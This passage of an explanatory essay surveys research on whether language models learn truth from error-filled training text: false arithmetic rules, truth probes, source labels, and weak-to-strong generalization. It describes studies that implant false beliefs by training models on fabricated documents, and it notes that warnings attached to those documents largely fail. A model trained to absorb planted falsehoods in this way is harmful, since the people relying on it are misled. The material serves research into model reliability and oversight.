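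The model then tends to favor the more common system. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when the rule supplied 80%, the figure rose to 90%. Rival schools in philosophy are more like this case than like random errors, because each gives fairly consistent answers. A model trained on their writings would presumably favor the school that writes the most.

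Another experiment used errors that looked random but followed a rule. Each wrong answer was the right answer plus one of ten fixed numbers, selected by a digit calculated from the problem. A model that worked out the rule could predict every error. The right answer's share fell below 50% in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. When the selection depended on two or three digits, the models learned the rule less well and the share rose back towards 50%.

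This suggests that a model's ability to filter out errors depends on whether it can learn to predict them. A mistaken theory that tells people exactly what to write in each case would then be much harder to filter out than careless mistakes. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the models still gave the right answer more probability than the particular wrong answer in the text. In models with at least 418 million parameters, the right answer had between 64% and 72% of the two answers' combined probability. Krestnikov notes that the models may just have been less sure of the right answer.

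### The claims that did not survive

Krestnikov withdrew the first version's claim that a second false rule is enough to bring back the preference for truth. In that version, the smallest model chose the right answer in 47% of comparisons with one false rule, 78% with two and 88% with ten. But copying produces such a jump when the wrong answers split their half of the probability. On the corrected measure, the right answer's share was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

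The more general claim, that models favor the truth more as the false system becomes harder to compress, also failed. Krestnikov tested four sets of errors, each taking longer to describe than the last, so the right answer's share should have risen from one set to the next. In the 86-million-parameter models, it was 55.6% for the shortest set and between 51% and 53% for the other three. The shortest set was a single false rule, and it is the one exception to the finding that models have no bias against consistent false rules. The right answer's share against this rule was above 50% at every model size, although the margin shrank from about 13 points in the smallest models to 6 in the largest. It isn't clear why this rule did worse than the others.

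An analysis with the compression program gzip had also seemed to support the claim, because conditions with less compressible errors had higher scores on the old test. The relationship reversed when Krestnikov recalculated it with the corrected measure for the experiments with one to ten false rules, but with only five data points, the reversal could be due to chance. The revised paper keeps compression as one interpretation of the difference between random errors and a single false rule, but no longer treats it as something the experiments measured.

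Krestnikov replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or by a fixed scheme in which, for example, France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models were then trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs. With the fixed scheme, they preferred the original in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so they did not favor the truth. With random replacements, they preferred it in about 70%. Earlier versions of the paper presented this as evidence that the effect extends to natural language, but it shows nothing, because there are so many possible wrong names that a model that merely copied its training text would prefer the original nearly every time.

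The corrected measure does not work there either. It adds up an average of 2,764 wrong alternatives per paragraph, and even a model trained only on unaltered text scored less than 6% instead of about 100%. We therefore still don't know whether training on ordinary prose favors the truth over scattered errors. A further experiment, which mixed contradictory mathematics into web text, also relies on the old test.

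Many summaries still repeat the older claims. For example, the website OpenTrain carries an earlier abstract in which Krestnikov claims that models' accuracy in extracting the correct signal rises from 65% to 85% as they get larger.

### Evidence against the false rule

In real science, a false theory eventually makes predictions that fail. The first version of the paper tested whether such failures help. Under the false rule, a × b equals a × (b − 1), so ten groups of five make 40, but the text then reported that someone had counted 50 items. In the setup with the most evidence, half of the problems included such observations.

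It made no difference. On test problems without observations, the models still preferred the right answer in only about 49% of comparisons. Each problem had only one wrong answer, so copying doesn't distort this result. Krestnikov's explanation is that the failures were regular. The false rule always falls short by exactly *a*, and the models learned that shortfall as another rule.

The next experiment added excuses for the false theory's failed predictions. The excuse for the one above might read, "In this case 5 is prime, so we add the base once more." Because each excuse was different, Krestnikov expected the false theory to take more space to store, making the models less likely to adopt it. The models preferred the right answer in 48% of comparisons, again no better than chance.

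These results are some evidence that a model will not reject a theory simply because the same text reports its failures. But the models had only 3.5 million parameters and could barely do the mathematics, so they were unlikely to draw conclusions about a theory from its failed predictions, though a much larger model might.

Two other experiments hint that connections to other subjects can help models choose the right answer. When Krestnikov tied the false rules to checks in other areas of mathematics, the models chose correctly in 60% to 71% of comparisons, up from about 50%. Adding correct problems from neighboring areas raised the figure for calculus from 35% to 56% when those problems made up a quarter of the text, but the figure fell again when they made up half. Neither result has a corrected measurement, so both are weak evidence that models favor the right answer over a shared error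 when the rest of the record contradicts the error.

### Related experiments

Krestnikov worked alone, using artificial mathematics and models much smaller than commercial ones. No one seems to have independently replicated the results yet, but other controlled studies are relevant to parts of the question.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on addition that wraps around at 113, like the hours on a clock, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. They replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. The networks memorized these errors and, with this many of them, answered new problems badly, but they had also learned the correct rule. Networks that learn this kind of addition store it as wave patterns in their internal numbers. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, the networks answered new problems with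 almost perfect accuracy.

So scattered errors can hide a rule that a network has learned. Liu and Lu could recover the rule because they knew from earlier mathematical work what the correct solution looks like inside a network. Their more general method, which does not need this knowledge, worked less well. Nobody knows what the correct answer to a disputed question in philosophy would look like inside a network. *To grok or not to grok* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind of arithmetic, found that common techniques for discouraging memorization, such as keeping a network's internal numbers small, kept networks from memorizing the wrong answers while they still got all the uncorrupted examples right.

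Today's language models have usually seen a fact many times before they see a false version of it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts. Some of the statements were false, and the false statements about a given fact always contained the same error, such as giving gold's atomic number as 78 instead of 79. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% of the time when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

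Earlier training probably explains why the false answers did not do better in an even mix. That training protected the models only up to a point, and size did not help much. The largest model had the highest rate of false answers, about 64%. The share of unclear answers stayed between roughly 25% and 35% throughout, so the models mostly switched from right answers to wrong ones without becoming more hesitant. This fits Brette's remark that contradictory text does not produce doubt.

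A model can also stop repeating a false statement but still make errors in the same direction. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes models trained on Facebook posts that gave a false number of charges for deliberately lit fires, 183 instead of 24. Later in training, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but the numbers the models gave instead were still too high. The researchers checked each reply against two limits, 50 and 100, that a decision might depend on. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 of 96 to 86 over the same period. Models trained on neutral text produced 68 wrong outcomes, so the false posts account for only part of the problem. Models trained on corrected posts produced 48, but none of them gave the true number.

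## Can a model tell reliable writing from unreliable writing?

In Krestnikov's experiments, the text around a solution gave no clue to whether it was right. Ordinary text offers more clues. A page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognizes the first claim as false can predict the second one better. Training rewards the better prediction, even though nobody has labeled either claim as true or false.

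### A reward for spotting falsehoods

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built this idea into a model small enough to take apart. Their training text consists of pairs of statements, for instance one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ (rho), both statements are correct. Otherwise, chance picks both answers. A model that works out from the first statement which kind of pair it is reading has an easier time with the second. If there are many possible answers, the saving per pair approaches

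−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. That is one bit when half of the pairs are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The incentive to notice falsehoods is therefore weak in a mostly accurate record, though it never quite disappears.

It is less clear whether falsehoods cluster in ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the events were marked false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A "false" event may be a strike that the journalist correctly reports as called off, so the figures are poor evidence about whether mistakes cluster.

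### Inside the one-layer model

As the model reads, it updates a list of numbers, called its state, which can be pictured as an arrow. The words "the capital of France" add an arrow for the expected answer, Paris. The answer given in the text then subtracts its own arrow. If that answer is Paris, the two arrows cancel, but if it is Rome, both remain and make the state longer.

The network then rescales every state to the same length. Suppose the state has length 1 after a true statement, and that the mismatch after a false one adds a part of length 1 at right angles, making the total length about 1.41. Rescaling both states to length 1 shrinks the original part to about 0.71 after a false statement and leaves it unchanged after a true one. This makes the model more confident in its next memorized answer after a true statement. It also puts the two cases on opposite sides of a flat boundary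 in the space of the model's internal numbers. Researchers call the direction across such a boundary a truth direction.

In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true pairs, the model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. For thousands of batches after that, it gave the memorized answer with near certainty even when the preceding statement was false. The truth direction emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the model became less sure of its memorized answers after a false statement. The direction emerged later with 99.9% true pairs and did not emerge when all pairs were true. Small networks of a more standard design went through the same two phases on simple English sentences.

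In these experiments, the "true" answer means the one that appears most often with a subject in the training text. A model trained this way on the biology of 1950 would therefore classify a page that gave the correct human chromosome count as unreliable.

### Checks in larger models

Large language models have truth directions too. Researchers find them by training a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal numbers. A probe by Ravfogel and colleagues separated true statements from altered ones with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. As the theory predicts, the model gave the right ending of a sentence about 4.6 times more probability after two true statements than after two false ones. When the researchers shifted the model's internal state along the truth direction, that probability tended to rise even after false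 statements.

They also examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in its training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%. Meanwhile, a probe's score for telling true surroundings from false ones rose from 0.59 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two phases overlapped much more than in the small model, and the rescaling step did not seem to create the direction. The one-layer model thus shows one way a truth direction can arise, but large models may well use another.

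Researchers disagree about how general these directions are. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), the truth direction for plain affirmative statements lines up better with a more general truth direction in more capable models. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rewords statements without changing their meaning, applies three kinds of probe to four families of models, and concludes that models separate true from false statements by relying on superficial resemblance to training text. If that is right, a truth direction would help least with a new argument in philosophy, because such an argument resembles little existing writing.

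### Personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They proposed that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can group such writers into a "persona", infer from the context which persona is writing, and continue the text as that persona would.

They tested this on Alpaca, an early chatbot model, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that blood type affects personality. A probe could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful before Alpaca had written any of it, but only moderately well, scoring about 65% on a standard measure of classification.

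Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining 164, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Training on false answers lowered it to 10% and 7% respectively. The training questions did not contain the facts needed for the test, so Alpaca must have learned something more general. But part of what it learned may have been to answer "no", which is often right because many of the questions rest on a false premise. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

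A second experiment used invented arithmetic, so that the researchers could decide who was truthful. Simulated authors wrote equations using symbols that each had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the text, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. A model trained on this version could extend an author's habits to a symbol it had never seen that author use.

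In the other version, the authors who set the pattern were each right about two of four symbols and wrong about the rest. The model predicted that even the most truthful new author would be wrong about an unfamiliar symbol, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about it. Every true meaning appeared somewhere in the text, but no group of authors was consistently right. Unsettled fields are probably more like this version. A philosopher who is right about free will may be wrong about consciousness, and a model has no way to identify the authors who are right about both.

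The arithmetic models also computed both the true and the false result of an equation, whichever author had supposedly written it. Probes could read both results from the model's internal numbers, and the model seemed to pick between them at the end. This would explain why a little further training can make a model much more truthful, provided that it already computes the true answer.

### Style and reputation

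In 2024, Li and colleagues measured how much style affects which facts a model prefers when texts conflict. They invented 1,000 people, wrote contradictory biographies of each in two styles, with five texts per style, and trained the model Llama-2-7B on all of them. A model indifferent to style would prefer each version about half the time. Llama-2 preferred facts in newspaper style to facts in novel style in 64% of test statements, and to facts in social media style in 61%. It preferred correctly spelled text to misspelled text about 60% of the time. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

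The same researchers then looked for the cause of the preference. They attributed facts about people to two groups of invented newspapers, then added texts about some of those people that mostly agreed with the first group. The model came to favor the first group even on people who had no extra texts. When both groups had equal support, it favored neither. The preference for newspaper style also disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal support, and it reversed when nine in ten of the extra texts agreed with the novels. Models evidently favor formal prose because it tends to agree with other texts in ordinary training data, rather than for the style itself.

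Reputation has a similar effect when a prompt contains conflicting sources. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. They also favored popular sources over less popular ones, and most slightly favored people with academic titles.

### Labeling the source

Developers can also tell a model where a text comes from. Allen-Zhu and Li ran an early test of this in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), training small models on text that was seven-eighths junk. The junk could cut the useful knowledge a model stored by a factor of 20, even when the useful text was repeated just as many times. Putting a special marker before every useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two, although the model was never told what the marker meant. With the marker and three times as many repetitions, the loss vanished.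 But the junk consisted of random facts about other invented people and never contradicted the useful facts. The marker kept the model from wasting capacity on junk, which is easier than choosing between conflicting claims.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried labels on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the name of the website in front of each page, and for the last 10% they left it out, so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests. To reach the same average without labels, a model needed 50% more text. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

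The names apparently help in training by marking which texts belong together, not by showing which sources are reputable. When Gao and colleagues replaced every name with a meaningless code, the average stayed at 56.7%, and labels that described a page's topic worked almost as well. After training, however, the choice of name did make a difference. The model answered 61% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when the name of a trivia website was placed before them, compared with 54% for the name of the forum 4chan. Even the name of a nonexistent quiz site improved its answers.

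Labels also have a drawback. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden properties of a short text, and about as good with a long one. This could matter in practice because users' questions are often short and seldom come with a label.

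A label could also grade the text instead of naming its source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tests quality scores and other labels, placed either before or after a page. When the labels come after the page, the model has to learn to predict them. A rater would have to score each contested argument, and could grade how careful it is but not tell whether its conclusion is true.

### Misconceptions and warnings

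These clues often fail even where the truth is well known. TruthfulQA, published in 2021, found that the models of the time repeated many common misconceptions. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, perhaps because they were better at imitating what people write. According to Joshi and colleagues, later work found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size.

Scores on the test have since become hard to interpret. The questions and answers have been public for five years, so newer models have probably seen them in training. Joshi and colleagues also got their full improvement from only about 160 training examples, so a high score may reflect a little post-training and be almost no evidence of what a model learned from the written record. Small models without post-training still did badly in 2025. Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 35% after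 ordinary training and 38.5% after training with website names.

The plainest clue that a text is unreliable would be a note stating that it is false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) added such notes to invented documents. One note stated that the document was meant to make a language model believe something false. When asked, models easily recognized these documents as untrustworthy. Training on them still strengthened the models' belief in the contents, and the notes clearly weakened this effect only for the most outlandish claims.

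*Negation Neglect* (2026) extended this to larger models and much stronger warnings. The researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They wrote documents that presented each claim as fact, then added several sentences before and after the text explaining that the story was fabricated. They trained a separate copy of the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents for each claim.

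Before training, the model affirmed the claims in 2.5% of its answers. After training on the documents with warnings, it affirmed them in 88.6%, almost as often as after training on the same documents without warnings (92.4%). When the original model had the documents with warnings in its prompt, it affirmed the claims only 15.3% of the time. The model could follow the warnings while reading them, but training on the documents taught it only the claims.

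Wording made a large difference. When the warnings also gave the true facts, such as who won the race, the model affirmed the claims 39.9% of the time. When the negation was part of the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the model affirmed one claim 0% of the time and another 7%. In a smaller model, documents that described the claims as fiction or as very unlikely still raised belief in them from 12% to above 97%.

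Training on one claim at a time is an extreme case. Pretraining mixes a false story with many texts that contradict it, and models do learn that Harry Potter is fiction. Still, much of the writing in unsettled fields has the same form as the texts that misled the model. Philosophers often spend pages on the best case for a view before they reject it in a paragraph, and a history of biology may explain Painter's count in detail and correct it only at the end. A model trained on such texts could plausibly learn the rejected claim as true.

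Retracted papers have this form too, since a journal usually adds a notice and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. *Negation Neglect* describes some rough early tests with such papers. In some cases, a model gave a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about its topic, yet correctly reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. These cases are only suggestive, because the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction, which have no notice.

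### When careful and careless authors write alike

Style helps a model identify reliable writing only if reliable and unreliable authors write in different styles. Suppose careful authors write half of the texts in a field and are right 90% of the time, while careless authors write the other half and are right 50% of the time. If 80% of the careful texts and 20% of the careless ones are formal, formal texts are right 82% of the time and informal ones 58%. If both groups are equally formal, formal and informal texts are each right 70% of the time.

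Academic philosophy is close to the second case. Philosophers who believe in free will publish in the same journals as those who don't, write in the same style and have similar educations. Style and venue may let a model discount a rambling forum post, and source labels may help it track which school holds which view, but none of these gives it a reason to prefer one school to another.

The same clues are misleading when prestigious sources share an error. In 1950, the mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes appeared in formal prose in specialist journals, and other texts agreed with it. On the age of the Earth, a model that went by reputation would have wrongly favored Kelvin over his own assistant.

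A model might judge reliability better from an author's small errors than from prestige. An author who gets a sum or a quotation wrong may be careless elsewhere too, and if errors cluster in this way, training rewards a model for noticing. But this helps with an unsettled question only if authors who are careful about details also tend to judge the larger question well. Painter did not, because he carefully reported evidence against his own chromosome count and still kept to it.

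## Can a model surpass a teacher that is often wrong?

In post-training, a model usually learns from answers supplied by a teacher, which may be a person or another model. In an unsettled field, many of those answers will be wrong, and a model that copied its teacher perfectly would copy the mistakes too. But the model has already read a great deal by then, and may know more about the subject than its teacher.

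In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a capable model can outdo a weaker teacher. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the people. The students usually outperformed their teachers, which researchers now call weak-to-strong generalization.

### The experiments of 2023

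Burns and colleagues trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task, then used it to label new examples, many of them incorrectly. They trained a larger model, the student, only on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best result one could hope for from the student.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

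(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 78%, the student has recovered 18 of 30 percentage points, or 60% of the gap. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its flaws, recovers 0% of the gap, as the research group EleutherAI points out. If the student does worse than its teacher, the percentage is negative.

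The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They are far behind today's models, but researchers still use the same set-up.

The results differed greatly between three kinds of task. On 22 language tests, which Burns and colleagues turned into yes-or-no questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, but students close in size to their teachers sometimes recovered more than 40%. When predicting which of several chatbot replies people preferred, students recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%. This third task is the most like grading philosophical arguments, because the correct label is itself a human judgment.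 Burns and colleagues could not explain why students recovered so much less on it than on the language tests.

Some simple changes helped. One, used on the language tests, was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another, used in chess, was to train a chain of models of increasing size, each of which taught the next. No method worked on every task. Rewarding confidence would also backfire if pretraining had left the student with a false belief. A model trained on the biology of 1950, for example, would be slower to learn the correct chromosome number from its teacher.

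### Why a student can beat its teacher

Burns and colleagues think that a student often has most of the relevant knowledge already, and that it mainly learns from the teacher's labels which task to do. They tested this by training probes on the model's internal activations. A probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the large base model, while training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they trained the large model on the teacher's flawed labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe averaged 78%, so training on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model.

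A student can also learn cues that its teacher misses. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved this for simple networks that classify images in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. In their illustration, a dog's face is an easy cue and its tail is a hard one. A teacher that recognizes only faces has to guess when a photo shows only a tail, but it correctly labels photos that show both. The student can learn from those photos that tails go with dogs, and can then label the photos on which its teacher was guessing, as long as enough photos show both cues.

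How long the student trains also matters. With plenty of data, Oh and colleagues' student became almost perfect while it still disagreed with many of the teacher's labels, but it lost its advantage over the teacher when they kept training it until it fitted every label. Burns and colleagues found that when the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. On the language tests, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but they could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers.

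The teacher's errors also seem hard to learn. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did, although larger models can memorize more. Perhaps a small model's mistakes follow no pattern that a large model can easily pick up.

### How much the student gains

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how large the improvement should be when the answers are numbers. They measured errors as average squared differences and proved that

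student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The misfit is the average squared difference between the teacher's answers and the trained student's. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least this amount, so if the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

Suppose houses are worth $3,000 per square meter, and a student learns from an appraiser's valuations to predict price as a multiple of floor area. One appraiser adds to or subtracts from the true value according to the color of the front door, which has nothing to do with size or value. The student sees only the floor area, so it can't reproduce these errors. They cancel out over many houses, so the student settles on $3,000 and is more accurate than the appraiser. Another appraiser, whose errors could be just as large on average, values every house 10% too high. The student can reproduce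 this error exactly by settling on $3,300, so the misfit is zero and the student is no more accurate than the appraiser.

The proof represents each possible set of answers as a point in space. Training moves the student to the point nearest the teacher that the student can reach. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can reach the truth, and that it can reach every point between any two points it can reach. The lines from the trained student to the truth and to the teacher then form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

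In tests on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility, the student's gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to tasks in which a model chooses between categories.

The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, so it does not guarantee that a student is right whenever it disagrees with its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. The same thing happened when they gave both models very little data in the earlier stage of training, because the simpler model then learned the more useful representation. In a young science with few results, a large model could likewise turn out not to be the stronger one.

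### When the student copies the mistake

A student model will copy a predictable error, such as valuing every house 10% too high, because doing so is the easiest way to match its labels. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments also copied some errors, and their rate of agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, the two must share a wrong answer on at least 15% of the questions. In early experiments with artificial teachers, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. This fits Krestnikov's finding that models trained on mathematics favored the right answer, if at all, only over errors they could not predict.

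A language model may copy people's errors more easily than it copies a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that models trained on human text may get very good at predicting what people will say, and could then give the answer a person would give instead of their own best answer. This is a serious problem in an unsettled field, because pretraining has already exposed the model to the mistakes a human teacher is likely to make. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* attributes the method's limits to the quality of the teacher and to training too long on its labels.

 

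According to that 2025 paper, the teacher's stated confidence matters as well as its accuracy, so a model taught by an overconfident school of thought could learn its overconfidence along with its views.

A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The results differ because a student inherits the errors it can represent and drops the rest. For example, the teacher's error might consist of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student might have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. The student's error would then be 3 if it inherits the small part and 6 if it inherits the large one.

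Li and Cai also proved that unlabeled data may not show which teacher to follow. They constructed two worlds with the same two teachers, A and B. Each teacher gives the same answers and produces the same student in both worlds, but the correct answers differ. The error of teacher A's student is 1 higher than its teacher's in one world and 3 lower in the other. For teacher B, the two worlds are reversed. Someone who sees only the teachers' and students' answers can't tell which world they are in.

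A few correct labels can settle the open comparisons between teachers. The number needed depends on how many comparisons are open, not on the size of the student. The proofs cover only simple learners whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes the full training of a language model. For a disputed question in philosophy, however, there are no correct labels to add.

### Correcting the labels first

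In label refinement, a strong model is given some of the teacher's labels as examples and writes new answers, which become the training data in place of the teacher's labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the teacher and the strong model's prior knowledge are both biased, label refinement and training directly on the teacher's labels can each leave an error that no amount of data removes.

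The proof treats a model as a mixture of "concepts", for example a careful persona and a careless one, in the wrong proportions. Suppose the model starts with a 10% weight on the careful persona, which is 20 times as likely as the careless one to produce the teacher's examples. By Bayes' rule, seeing those examples raises the weight on the careful persona to 69%, so 31% of the new answers still come from the careless one. Refining answers to more questions doesn't help, because the model starts from 10% each time. Showing it more examples at once would help if they reliably pointed to the careful persona, but a biased teacher's examples may not.

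Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that would work in theory. It takes the proportions of the concepts from the teacher and the answers for each concept from the strong model. In a small test, GPT-4o-mini learned a persona this way without losing accuracy, while plain training made it less accurate and refinement transferred the persona only partly. They call the procedure idealized because it depends on telling the concepts apart. In philosophy, that would mean separating good reasoners from bad ones by their writing alone. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment suggests that a model can't do this when every author is right about some things and wrong about others.

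### Choosing which labels to trust

Teachers become less reliable when the material is unfamiliar. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used teachers trained on ordinary photographs to label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student trained on those labels did worse than its teacher. Experts in a young science may face a similar problem when they judge new kinds of evidence by the standards of an older field.

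Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and first trains the student only on examples where they all agree. Training then alternates between updating the student and reweighting the teachers, with more weight going to teachers whose labels fit the student's predictions. On three collections of real images, RAVEN with three teachers raised the average gap recovered from 1.8% to 16.1%. The teachers' average accuracy was 45.6%, the ordinary student's 46.8% and the RAVEN student's 52.0%, while the ceiling was about 84%. The most accurate teacher usually got the most weight, although training never used the true labels.

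The percentage of the gap recovered can also make a small gain look large. On questions from an American medical exam, RAVEN recovered 43% of the gap with one student, but the gap was only 1.9 percentage points, so the gain was 0.8 points. The tests are also limited because most used teachers that differed only in their random starting values. If all the teachers had learned the same mistake, RAVEN would classify the affected examples as easy and train on them first.

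In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal numbers whether each label was correct, and kept only the labels with the highest scores. Those numbers can indicate that an answer is wrong even when the answer looks confident.

One teacher, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered only 52.6% of general-knowledge questions correctly, but 98% of its labels that passed the filter were right. Training on these filtered labels raised the score of a student with 14 billion parameters from 79.4% to 87.1%, about the same as training on correct answers (87.0%). However, the student also reached 86.0% with labels picked at random from the same teacher. Presumably it already had most of the knowledge it needed, and even bad labels were enough for it to learn what the test required. In competition mathematics, filtered labels from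 a teacher that solved only about 4% of the problems raised a student's score from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% for correct answers and 19.6% for unfiltered labels.

The small network must be trained on questions with known answers, and it would learn any mistakes in the answer key. The questions can come from a different test, but the method worked less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. For philosophy, one could train the network on settled questions in logic, but nobody knows whether its judgments would carry over to disputed philosophical questions.

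In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) judged the individual steps of an argument instead of whole answers. They worked in a young field, predicting how switching off one gene in a cell affects another. A language model wrote 351,000 reasoning traces (the written steps leading to an answer), and several weak judges marked each step as right or wrong. Some judges were language models that read the step. Others continued the argument from that step several times and counted how often they reached the correct answer.

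Chan and colleagues then sorted the steps by whether the judges agreed on the step itself and whether they agreed on the 20 most similar steps. They trained a scoring model on the judges' majority verdicts and used it to pick the best of eight traces for each question. On a cell type the scoring model had not seen in training, the chosen traces had an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed effects and false alarms) of 64.0%, compared with 55.6% for a simple majority vote among answers. Training on 100,000 traces with a balanced mix of reliable and unreliable steps did slightly better than training on all 351,000, at about 64.5%. Training only on steps with both kinds of agreement used 62% of the labels and worked nearly as well as training on every step.

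This experiment is the closest of these to reasoning in a young science, but the judges had the large advantage of knowing the correct final answer to every question, which biologists had already found by experiment. Only the steps in between were uncertain. The F1 score also counts only final answers, so it is only indirect evidence that the chosen steps were sound. And the theory behind the method assumes that similar steps are equally correct, but two philosophical arguments can differ by one word when only one of them is valid.

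### What unsettled fields lack

In all of these experiments, the researchers could check the student against correct answers. Burns and colleagues did so many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tests. In philosophy, nobody can score the teacher or train a ceiling model on correct answers, so nobody can measure the gap between the two. Some of the language tests did cover ethics, but a high score on those means that the student agrees with the dataset's answers. In a young science, later experiments may supply the missing answers.

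The teacher models used by Burns and colleagues had also learned from correct answers, and they made mistakes because they were small, not because they had learned something false. But the biologists of 1950 had all learned the same wrong chromosome number, so even a large group of them would have taught it to a student.

Burns and colleagues point out another advantage the students had. Their pretraining text probably contained good material on many of the tasks, including science questions much like those in the tests, so the labels only had to bring out what the students had already learned. In a young science, the right answer may not be in the record. In philosophy, the record may well contain the right answer, but it also contains rival answers defended just as skillfully, and a teacher's flawed labels could bring out any of them.

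One experiment suggests that a student can surpass its teacher without having already seen the correct answers. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a model that had learned from unlabeled images, and the student did much better than AlexNet. But those images still showed what the objects looked like. The equivalent in a young science would be sound observations, or sound theory from a neighboring field, that people had not yet interpreted correctly. Perry had such theory to draw on when he criticized Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, because physicists already understood convection.

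Parts of philosophy come closer to the conditions of these experiments. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises often has a definite answer, and pretraining includes a great deal of good logic and mathematics. With that background, a student might learn to judge validity better than its teacher, provided the teacher can usually tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Testers could check this on arguments whose validity they know. But philosophers' disagreements are usually about whether the premises are true, and there the student would have no such help.

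## Do flawed arguments teach flawed reasoning?

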